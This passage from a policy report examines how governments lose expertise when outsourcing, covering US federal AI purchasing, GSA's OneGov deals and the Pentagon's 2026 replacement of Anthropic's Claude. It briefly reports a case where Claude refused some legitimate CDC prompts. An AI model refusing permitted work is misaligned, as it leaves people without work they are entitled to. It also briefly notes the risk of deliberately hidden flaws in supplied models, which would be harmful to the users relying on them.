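Officials at all five agencies said they had trouble getting access to technical experts. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because GAO chose the difficulties that most of the agencies had raised and then confirmed them with the others, and because few officials would refuse more technical staff. The individual accounts are more convincing. At Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to help assess benefit claims had too little technical expertise and struggled to write good criteria for choosing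 a supplier. At Homeland Security, a team buying software to detect cyber threats relied on specialists to oversee the supplier, and fell behind when it had trouble getting them.

### When the supplier makes the first move

The software GSA bought to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment came with a chatbot. GSA officials told the auditors that they had not asked for the chatbot, which the supplier had offered as an extra. Veterans Affairs similarly acquired AI as part of a medical software package.

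An agency that starts from its own need has to define that need. It might decide that maintenance staff should be able to find the right repair procedure within a minute, and that the tool must never invent one. Suppliers can then compete to meet these requirements, and the agency can reject a chatbot that doesn't meet them.

When the supplier initiates the purchase, the agency sees a finished product and asks whether it looks useful. It may never decide how many wrong answers it can accept, or whether a better search box would have been enough. Any specification it writes later will probably describe the product it already has.

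GAO also warned that these purchases may lack contract terms on AI, which raises the risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a decline in a model's reliability over time. Without an agreed level of accuracy, an agency would find it hard to prove that the model had drifted.

Suppliers often know what is possible before their customers do, and an agency that accepts their unsolicited offers can get new technology much sooner. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the product is no longer innovative. If an agency has someone who can write requirements, it could write its own before accepting an offer and still get most of the benefit.

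### Maven, from first funding to follow-on contracts

Maven is a military programme that uses AI to search images for possible targets, which people then assess. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, part of the Defense Department, runs the programme. The agency's officials told GAO frankly what went wrong.

The Defense Department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as quickly as possible. The programme gave fairly small contracts to several AI companies to test their products before committing to larger purchases. This was a sensible way to compare suppliers, but the early contracts did not specify in enough detail what the AI had to do. The companies were supposed to deliver improvements every week, and officials found that they could not hold the companies to account for what was delivered.

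The officials also had to decide which data and software rights the government needed so that it could hold a competition later. They held a two-day meeting on the subject with lawyers, contract staff and programme managers, but still felt afterwards that they needed more training.

Maven's officials then began adding measures of model performance to their requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. They built teams that included computer scientists, software engineers and testers, and studied past costs to estimate the system's future running costs. The programme seems to have learned how to write a good specification by first buying without one. That can work when the first contracts are small and the buyer has enough experts to learn from those contracts.

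The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a clearer need but less time. It wanted a tool to help communities draft plans for coping with natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA ordered the tool under an existing one. This limited the terms it could add, so it couldn't require the supplier to keep testing the tool after the award. By February 2026 FEMA had stopped using the tool, though not necessarily for that reason.

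### Lessons that nobody recorded

Some agencies judged their suppliers well. The Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for its new combat vehicles at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. Veterans Affairs tried a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, but judged the improvement too small to justify the extra cost and dropped it in January 2023, before putting it into regular use.

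The Veterans Affairs team did not record what it had learned, although the department was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that a system for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing between types of home. They told the supplier but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract. Officials at every agency told GAO that they'd had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

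In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, GAO recommended that Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA each require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to a shared online library that GSA manages. All four agreed. Homeland Security promised a revised guide by the end of July 2026, and Veterans Affairs aimed to finish by 1 August. GSA said it had a plan, and Defense said only that it agreed.

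A library of good contract clauses would be cheap and would save a lot of repeated effort. It would help less with judging a supplier's work, since an official can copy a clause about accuracy without knowing how to measure accuracy.

### The technologists who left

Until 2025 the government had two well-known teams of technologists that agencies could call on, both dating from 2014. 18F, a unit of GSA, built software for other agencies and helped them buy it. The US Digital Service, based in the White House, sent engineers to repair troubled systems. It grew out of the rescue of HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website, which failed at launch.

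On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the home of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort associated with Elon Musk. The stated purpose was to modernise federal technology and make the government more efficient. About 40 staff lost their jobs in February. Another 21 resigned together, writing that they would not use their skills to compromise core government systems and that some of the people sent to interview them had shown limited technical ability. Musk called them political holdovers who would have lost their jobs anyway.

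GSA closed 18F on 1 March and dismissed its staff of about 90. Thomas Shedd, the official in charge, told them the unit was "non-critical". Former staff replied that they had been doing the kind of work DOGE claimed to want.

The shortage of experts that GAO reported predates these cuts, since all the contracts GAO examined were from before 18F closed. But the cuts removed about 150 people who could have helped relieve it. Across the whole government, about 317,000 people left in 2025 and 68,000 joined, according to Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. Most of those who left were not technologists.

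In December 2025 the administration was recruiting technologists again, launching the US Tech Force to bring people early in their careers into agencies for two years. Only about 10 people were at work in May 2026 and 60 in June. By November the programme had about 500, half the goal for its first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). One official blamed the delay on the government's lengthy onboarding process, and another blamed hiring rules that give preference to veterans.

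Kupor has described the problem much as the administration's critics would. "This government has starved for talent," he told graduates of the US Digital Corps, a fellowship for young technologists (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). His office has since told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans, and it wants at least a third of all outside hires to be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

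The Tech Force already has more than three times as many people as the two teams lost in early 2025. Its members may well know more about current AI than an official who has spent 20 years buying databases. But if a contract takes two years to award, a recruit who helps write the specification could leave before the supplier delivers anything. The Coast Guard had this problem with officers who moved every three or four years. 18F and the Digital Service also hired people for limited terms, though many arrived with years of experience.

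### The rules against lock-in

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy, issued the government's main rules on buying AI in April 2025. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), usually known as M-25-22, replaced a Biden administration memorandum. It covers contracts from competitions that opened on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts that agencies have chosen to extend since then. The General Services Administration (GSA) was still citing M-25-22 in its advice to buyers in November 2026.

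Under the memorandum, an agency should plan for leaving a supplier before choosing one. When it invites bids, it should ask for clear prices and licences, and for a way to transfer knowledge, data and models to a successor. The contract must include terms that reduce the risk that switching becomes too expensive, such as rights to any code or models the supplier produces under it. Once the agency decides not to extend the contract, it should agree with the supplier on the format of the data it will receive and when its access will end.

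OMB also wants agencies to test AI systems before buying them, as far as practicable, and to keep evaluating them afterwards. For independent tests, an agency must choose data that the supplier cannot see and that closely resembles what the system will handle in real use. A supplier that knew the test cases could adjust its product to pass them. Agencies should also consider requiring suppliers to notify them before adding new AI features, such as a chatbot the agency did not request.

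The rules have some large gaps. They exempt intelligence agencies and national security systems, so they probably don't cover Maven. They also exempt common commercial products in which AI plays a minor part, such as a word processor that suggests the next phrase.

The more serious weakness is that the rules depend on staff whom agencies struggle to find. M-25-22 calls for a team with varied expertise but, like the 2011 policy on critical functions, sets no minimum number of experts. Agencies may let the supplier do the testing if they monitor the work closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify. But they may still fail to review what they receive, as the Coast Guard did when it accepted boats without first reviewing its contractor's paperwork.

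GSA has also been drafting a standard contract clause on AI. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that the revised version might exclude open-source AI (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). These companies have commercial interests, but on this point they are closer to OMB, which lists open-source licences among the practices that encourage competition. An agency that can run a model on its own computers, or hire any of several firms to run it, is less vulnerable to a supplier's price rises.

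### AI for a dollar

In August 2025, after these rules were published but before they took effect, GSA began to offer agencies AI for almost nothing. The offers were part of OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates with technology companies for the whole government. GSA (2025) announced that any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. According to MeriTalk, the price included a year's access, unlimited use of advanced models for a further 60 days, and staff training. Anthropic also offered Claude for $1, and Google offered a package of Gemini AI tools for $0.47 per agency.

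By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Laura Stanton, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, argued that separate deals had wasted the government's buying power and left agencies with different terms for the same product. The offers also let agencies learn what AI could do for them before spending much money.

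GSA estimates the savings from the AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, or roughly $400 for each of 3.5 million employees. This estimate is probably too high, because agencies would not have bought AI for everyone at the normal price.

Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the real costs come later, because employees build their work around a tool while it is nearly free and the agency then has little leverage when it negotiates a renewal. The agency could still switch to another product, but its staff would lose months of accumulated projects and habits. She also points out that the government's purchasing rules include a warning against suppliers that bid below cost to win a customer.

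M-25-22 similarly encourages agencies to favour suppliers that avoid exclusive discounts and other incentives to concentrate spending with one company. The OneGov offers are not exclusive, so an agency could accept all of them for a few dollars and compare the products. That would be a good use of the trial year, but the agency would need staff with time to do it.

### What agencies pay afterwards

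The first offers were due to run out in September 2026. GSA extended some and replaced others. These are the terms for federal agencies in GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list it updated on 25 November. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which GSA now uses as its name for AI.)

| Product | Terms in November 2026 | Until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 50% discount on usage | December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 40% discount on usage | January 2029 |
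| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Neither requires a minimum purchase, so an agency can stop paying by no longer using the product. But an agency that paid $1 for ChatGPT in the first year would now pay $500,000 for a year of usage that normally costs $1 million.

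Bills of this kind are also hard to predict. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner, which complained that suppliers do not clearly explain how they count and charge for tokens. A few heavy users can account for much of the cost. An agency therefore needs someone who can tell which tasks require an expensive model.

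Google has extended its offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Google has not announced a price for after that date, although a reseller's website says customers will have to renew at a per-user price.

So far the government has kept more leverage than Tillipman feared. Two suppliers agreed to large discounts lasting more than two years, and three others still charge almost nothing. That competition may not last, and a percentage discount gives limited protection if the underlying price rises.

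GSA also runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to models from several companies. Its staff repeatedly run the leading models through a set of tests, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. The British nuclear inspectors wanted a buyer's experts to have this kind of regular practice. USAi was free until September 2026, but agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use.

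The Department of Health and Human Services shows how a trial can turn into a commitment. It gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025. As the $1 offer neared its end in October 2026, the department planned to give Anthropic a contract without a competition to keep Claude running, according to Bruce (2026), in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*. By then, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

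FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that the department intends to hold a broader competition later. A temporary contract is a reasonable way to avoid taking a tool from tens of thousands of people overnight, though the Post Office also extended its contract with Fujitsu a year or so at a time. Anthropic's rivals will have a much better chance if the department uses the extra time to find out what its staff need AI to do, instead of basing its requirements on what Claude does now.

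## The Pentagon's order to stop using Anthropic's models: a test of withdrawal

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Most agencies had to stop at once, but the Pentagon and others that already relied on Claude had six months to phase it out. In October an executive at Palantir, one of the Pentagon's main software suppliers, said the military had finished replacing Claude.

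That is much faster than the Post Office, which has been trying to leave Fujitsu since 2021. But the Pentagon swapped one company's AI for another's when several companies wanted the work. Its success is much better evidence that a government can change AI suppliers than that it could stop using AI for a task altogether.

### The dispute

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, gives the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military customers always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

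In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two.

The Pentagon argued that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He considered this a serious operational risk.

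Anthropic accepted that military decisions were the military's to make, but said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data on Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a company from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without restrictions. Using the act would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security.

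Anthropic refused. Just over an hour after Trump's order, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company. He added that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's actions in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government and had given it no chance to respond first. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. Lin also said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier.

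The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and in April it refused to suspend the second designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

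In late 2026, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own work and the work contractors did for it, but civilian agencies could use Claude again.

### Where Claude was in use

The most sensitive known use of Claude was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, the software behind much of the military's Maven programme. The system analyses intelligence and helps to select targets. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, reported that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reported that the military kept using Claude within Maven after the order to stop, in its campaign in Iran.

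On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, an instruction that also covered contractors. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems and remove anything from Anthropic by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). Contractors may have needed to search because products they bought from other companies can contain a model.

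Civilian agencies acted within days. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on its USAi platform, and the Treasury had removed them all by the end of the following week. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons ordered teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models.

### How long the Pentagon took

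The 180 days ended on 1 September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, that Palantir's work on Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would move by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon seems to have overrun its original deadline by about a month. It may have extended that deadline, since TechNews described the laboratory's date of 1 September as earlier than the Pentagon's own.

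In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" and that the change had no operational impact, as Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Michael and Sankar both had reasons to make the move sound easy, since Michael had recommended it and Sankar's company sells Maven.

Much of the evidence that could test their claims is classified. Michael did not say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or tasks. He and Sankar gave no cost, whereas the auditors could work out almost to the pound what Britain's tax authority paid to replace EDS. Public reports don't show how the Pentagon tested the new models in Maven, or whether these made more mistakes at first.

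There is also little evidence about exemptions. Lin mentions none in describing the 180-day instruction. The phase-out period was a large concession, because it let the military keep Claude during a war until a replacement was ready. Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, but those reports don't establish whether the agency had an exemption.

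### Switching to another company's model

A government can withdraw from an AI supplier by switching to another company's model, having a contractor remove the supplier's model from a product, or giving the work back to people. The Pentagon did the first two.

Switching is easiest when staff use a model through a chat window. On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, which already had Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Staff who used one of them to summarise reports could try another the same day.

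Michael said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. These users may have been comparing new models with an old version of Claude, because a model on a military system doesn't change until someone replaces it.

An unnamed official told DefenseScoop that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which could not work inside an email inbox or run agents, so this is not much evidence against the new models either. It does show that a good model is of limited use if the buyer cannot connect it to their other software.

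The Department of Health and Human Services shows how a buyer can put off switching. In early March it told staff that it would disable Claude, and asked them to work out where they depended on it and what could replace it. Lin's order later that month removed the immediate pressure to switch. In October the department planned a no-bid contract with Anthropic, which suggests that it had either found no good alternative or not finished looking.

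### Removing a model from a contractor's product

The Pentagon had to rely on Palantir to replace Claude in Maven. Palantir's engineers knew the software and could best identify which parts depended on Claude. Replacing the model may take only a small change to the code, but someone then has to check every prompt and workflow, because a different model can respond differently to the same instructions.

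Other contractors had similar problems. Trade associations told Lin's court that the government's actions had led to cancelled contracts, frozen partnerships and workflows "thrown into disarray". Some companies had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model to continue its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The associations represent companies with money at stake, but their account is more specific than the Pentagon's.

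Contractors also complained that they had no clear guidance on products that Anthropic's tools had helped to create. If a programmer used Claude to write part of a logistics system, the system will run without Claude but still contain the code Claude wrote. An order to remove "Anthropic's products" does not clearly cover such code, and applying the order to it would be very difficult to enforce.

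While the Pentagon was leaving Anthropic, it came to depend more on Palantir. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that Palantir's Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. The Pentagon can now change the model inside Maven, but this does not show whether it could replace Maven itself.

### Returning the work to people

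The order barely tested whether people could take the work back. Michael and Sankar described new models taking over from Claude, not analysts doing its work by hand. The nuclear inspectors' question was whether a buyer could do the work itself if the contractor disappeared, and for Maven that therefore remains unanswered. The military could fall back on the older systems that Maven replaced, but only if it still maintains them and has people who remember how to use them.

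Civilian agencies came closer to a test, because some lost Claude before they had a substitute. The agency emails and notices that Lin quotes show officials cutting off access, but not how staff coped afterwards. Many had used Claude for only a few months, and could presumably go back to drafting letters and summarising reports without it. An agency that had used AI for ten years and had hired fewer people as a result would find this much harder.

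### Rival suppliers or in-house experts?

The Pentagon's main advantage was having rival suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that there were many others to choose from, and within hours of the blacklisting OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American. Generals and commanders also began calling smaller AI companies, Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*.

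Signing a deal did not immediately give the Pentagon a working replacement. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael said that, whatever happened with Anthropic, it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". Anthropic's own vetting for a top-secret clearance had taken 18 months, so a buyer can have many suppliers to choose from on the open market and still have none ready to work on its secret systems.

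The Pentagon also had some expertise of its own. Before a new version of Claude went into service, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested it on prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with people's answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. The same skills would be very useful for choosing a replacement.

It is less clear that the people with these skills had much influence on the decision to drop Claude. In a memo on 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Lin found that this warning rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, since Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on a military system. The Pentagon's rules required its intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael did this himself while also negotiating the contract. He said his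 office had taken over such assessments for AI because of its expertise.

The government later argued that its real concern was tampering with future versions of Claude. This is a better argument, because tests can miss a deliberately hidden flaw. But the government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the Pentagon needs people who can look for hidden flaws in the replacements too.

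### When the supplier ends or limits the service

Here the customer ended the relationship, but a supplier can do the same. It might go bankrupt, retire a model, raise its prices or object to how a customer uses its product. A buyer therefore needs an exit plan even when it is happy with the service.

How much warning a government gets depends partly on where the model runs. The copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems would have kept working even if Anthropic had wanted to stop them. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and its limits on use existed only in the contract. But it could have refused to supply newer versions, and Michael worried that troops would have to use a model that had fallen behind rival models.

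A customer that uses a model over the internet can lose access overnight, even if the supplier doesn't choose to cut it off. Agencies that used Claude through USAi lost access because GSA removed the model.

A model can also refuse some tasks. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and Lin saw no evidence that anyone at the agency suspected malice. But during an outbreak, the agency's scientists would want a second model that they had already tested on the same questions.

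The Pentagon still faced a supplier's conditions after changing supplier. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash.

The six-month phase-out also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful, although Amodei had already offered to help. Such a threat would achieve little against a supplier that had run out of money. A government is much better off agreeing exit terms while the supplier still hopes for more work, as the Inland Revenue did with EDS.

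The federal rules on planning an exit probably don't cover Maven, but the Pentagon could follow them voluntarily. It would need an up-to-date list of the products that contain each model, its own copies of the important prompts and tests, and a second model that has already passed those tests. For work as serious as choosing targets, it would also need to practise working without any model.

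## What the cases share, where they differ, and what larger studies find

The eight cases differ in what the buyer handed over and in how well it could still specify the work, judge it and replace the supplier.

| Case | What the buyer handed over | Abilities lost or kept | How this came to light | What recovery cost or required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dounreay and British Energy, 1998–99 | Technical support for nuclear sites | Judging weakened in several fields; no workable plan for replacing key contractors | A power cut at Dounreay, then inspections | At Dounreay, almost ten years and about 340 more staff |
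| British nuclear operators today | Specialist analysis, manufacturing and construction | Must keep the ability to specify and judge, and plan for losing a contractor; some fall short | Routine inspections | Corrections and follow-up visits |
| Britain's tax authority, from 1994 | Running and building tax systems | Judging weakened; replaced its main supplier in 2004, then gave up the right to move services | Auditors' reports | Up to £700 million set aside for a gradual exit |
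| The Post Office, from 1996 | Its branch accounting system, and the technical evidence about it | Could not judge the system or leave the supplier | A lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters | Two failed attempts to leave; handover due in summer 2027 |
| The US Coast Guard, from 2002 | Designing a fleet, choosing suppliers and certifying their work | All three weak | Auditors' reports, deformed hulls and a hotline complaint | Years of rebuilding its staff |
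| The NHS data platform, from 2023 | Software that connects hospitals' records | Specified much of it; evaluated it late; cannot leave quickly | Parliamentary hearings before the contract's first term ended | A new competition, and a handover by March 2029 |
| US federal agencies buying AI | Tools ranging from chatbots to threat detection | Specifying often weak; judging mixed; replacing mostly untested | An 18-month audit | Shared records of lessons, and new technical recruits |
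| The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | AI models used in military systems | Could test models and swap one for another; nobody knows whether people could take over | A dispute over terms of use | About seven months, at an undisclosed cost |

Most of these cases are well documented because an auditor, a court or a parliamentary committee had reason to investigate. They are therefore poor evidence of how often contracting weakens a buyer, but much better evidence of how it happens.

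### How a buyer loses its expertise

The usual sequence begins when the people who know the work leave or move to the supplier. The remaining staff manage contracts instead of doing the work. The supplier soon knows more than they do about what the buyer needs, so it has a growing say in the specifications. The buyer also checks the results using the supplier's data. By then, leaving the supplier looks too risky, and the buyer extends the contract.

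None of the cases follows this sequence exactly. The tax authority comes closest, but it replaced its first supplier, and some of its own staff ran critical systems throughout. At British Energy's English company, the experts left before the contractors came.

Some buyers, such as the Post Office and the Coast Guard, had little of the relevant expertise to begin with. Many agencies buying AI are in the same position. Advice to keep experienced staff does little to help them, because they would have to recruit kinds of specialists they have never employed, and would need someone who can judge the applicants.

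The cases also differ in who wrote the specification. The supplier wrote most of the Coast Guard's, NHS England's own staff wrote much of theirs, and the Pentagon's Maven programme began without a good one.

Relying on the supplier's word did the most harm at the Post Office. But a buyer that could not have built a product may still be able to test it, as the Pentagon did when it tested new versions of Claude without Anthropic's supervision.

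Buyers are sometimes wrong about whether they can leave a contractor. The Coast Guard took over its integrator's role three years after officials called a switch unrealistic. The Pentagon might well have stayed with Anthropic for years if officials had waited for a convenient moment. The Post Office, by contrast, tried twice to leave its supplier and failed both times.

Only the nuclear operators have a regulator that can interrupt this sequence near the beginning.

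### Why the loss stays hidden

A supplier's staff can keep a service running well whether or not the buyer understands it, as they did for years at the tax authority. The buyer's knowledge matters most when something has to change, such as when a system needs replacing, a fault leads to a dispute, or the contract is about to end. A buyer can therefore go for years without discovering that it lacks this knowledge.

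Two security companies, G4S and Serco, charged the British Ministry of Justice for electronically tagging offenders who had left the country. According to Sasse (2019), the ministry discovered this only when it came to retender the contract, because officials had relied on the suppliers' data. Retendering forces a buyer to describe the work to outsiders, which usually means someone has to count it, so a buyer that keeps extending a contract misses this check.

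The loss is also hard to see in the budget. When an engineer leaves, the saving appears in this year's accounts. The cost may come five years later as a high price for an upgrade, and by then the buyer may have nobody who can tell that the price is high.

The Post Office is a partial exception, because subpostmasters kept reporting the problem. A buyer that does not understand a system can misread even plenty of evidence that the system is failing.

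### Do competent buyers get better results?

Eight cases are too few to test whether a buyer's competence matters on average, but studies of many contracts can. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) examines 122,533 US federal contracts for services and construction between 2010 and 2015. It measures the competence of each of 96 bureaus by averaging survey responses in which federal employees rated the overall quality of their own unit's work.

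Simply comparing bureaus would have been misleading, because the most competent ones often buy the most difficult things. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were rated the most competent, yet their contracts had worse delays and cost overruns than those of the Justice and Veterans Affairs departments, which were rated the least competent.

The researchers dealt with this by looking at deaths among fairly young, well-paid managers and office staff. Such deaths affect how well a bureau works but are unrelated to how difficult its contracts are, so the researchers could estimate how a bureau's competence affects its contracts.

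They found that raising competence by one standard deviation, a measure of how much bureaus typically vary, cut days of delay by 23%, cost overruns by 29% and the number of renegotiations by about half. If every bureau had been as competent as one highly rated NASA research centre, overruns would have fallen by about $2.6 billion a year.

This is fairly good evidence that competence causes better results. But a death also leaves a bureau with one fewer worker, so some of the delay may come from the smaller staff rather than lower competence. That distinction may not matter much to a government thinking of cutting its experts, because it would lose both their labour and their knowledge. The estimated effect also depends heavily on the method, since it is about ten times what a simple comparison gives.

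The study also concerns a broader quality than technical understanding. Decarolis and colleagues found signs that cooperation within an office mattered more than skills or incentives, and suggested that certifying individual purchasing officers may not be enough. Without cooperation, skill can go to waste, as it did when the comments of the Coast Guard's ship specialist were never reflected in the contractor's scores.

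Finally, the researchers measured whether contracts ran to plan, so an office could score well while buying something it did not need.

### Highway engineers and the cost of roads

American states plan and design their roads, then hire companies to build and repair them. *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024) compared the costs of 250 resurfacing projects, five from each state, and surveyed officials and contractors. States with more highway staff per resident paid less, with costs 16% lower for each standard deviation of extra staff. A later summary, *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?* (Liscow, 2026), restates this as 26% lower costs for each additional employee per 1,000 residents.

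The survey suggests a reason. Almost 90% of the officials said their department was short of staff, and many departments hire consultants to draw up plans. When plans are vague, contractors raise their bids to cover the risk. Every later change must then be negotiated, and officials named such changes as the most common cause of overruns. States where people were more worried about the cost of consultants also tended to pay more per mile.

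These results cannot establish cause, as the researchers acknowledge. A well-run state might employ more engineers but control its costs for other reasons. Only about 13.5% of the officials and 3% of the contractors contacted answered the survey. Most of the purchasing practices the researchers examined had no clear relationship with costs, so one or two of the relationships they did find could be due to chance.

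The same team found stronger evidence in California, where they could link about 1,700 highway projects to the engineers in charge (Liscow, Slattery and Nober 2025, *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*). They used pay to measure quality, rating engineers higher if they earned more than expected for their job title and the year. This measure is indirect, but California's pay scales are rigid, and engineers move up them partly through experience and performance. Replacing a project head at the 25th percentile of quality with one at the 75th was associated with a 14% lower cost per mile.

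Better construction supervisors kept overruns down, but they made no detectable difference to the total cost unless the project head was also good. This suggests that a buyer gains or loses most of the money when it plans and specifies the work, since a good inspector who arrives later can hold the contractor to the plan but can't do much to fix it.

The researchers also found that when the share of a district's engineers who retired in a year rose by one percentage point, average project costs rose by 4.3% and projects took about 12 days longer. The extra cost was about six times what the state saved in pay and benefits.

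This is stronger evidence of cause than the comparison of states, because many engineers retire soon after they qualify for a pension, and presumably few retire because next year's projects will be expensive. But the effect is surprisingly large for such a small change in staff. It was smaller and statistically uncertain for the median project, which suggests that a few very costly projects account for much of it. Retirements also increase the workload of everyone who stays, so, as with the federal study, it is hard to separate the effect of losing knowledge from the effect of having fewer staff.

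### How often governments take work back

Insourcing is routine in American local government, though the Post Office and tax authority cases might make it seem rare and painful. Warner and Hefetz (2012), in *Insourcing and outsourcing*, used survey data on 67 local services and found that between 2002 and 2007 local governments took services back about as often as they newly contracted them out. They took services back when contracting had not saved money, or when they found it hard to monitor the supplier and manage the market.

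The study links these decisions to managers' opinions and the features of each place and service. It is good evidence of how often governments make them and fairly good evidence of why, but it does not establish that services improved after they returned to government. Many local services are also much easier to restart than a national tax system.

Warner and Hefetz also point to a middle course, in which a local government provides part of a service itself and contracts out the rest. This preserves some competition and leaves the government with staff who could take over if the contractor failed. The British nuclear inspectors recommended something similar.

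British evidence on insourcing is thinner. Sasse, Nickson and colleagues' *Government outsourcing* (2020), a study for the British think tank Institute for Government, found no rigorous comparison of cost and quality before and after a service came in-house. The best example they could check was the agency that licenses Britain's drivers and vehicles, which took back its IT. Over two years its staff costs rose by about £11.8 million, but it saved more than £60 million, largely by spending less on IT contractors.

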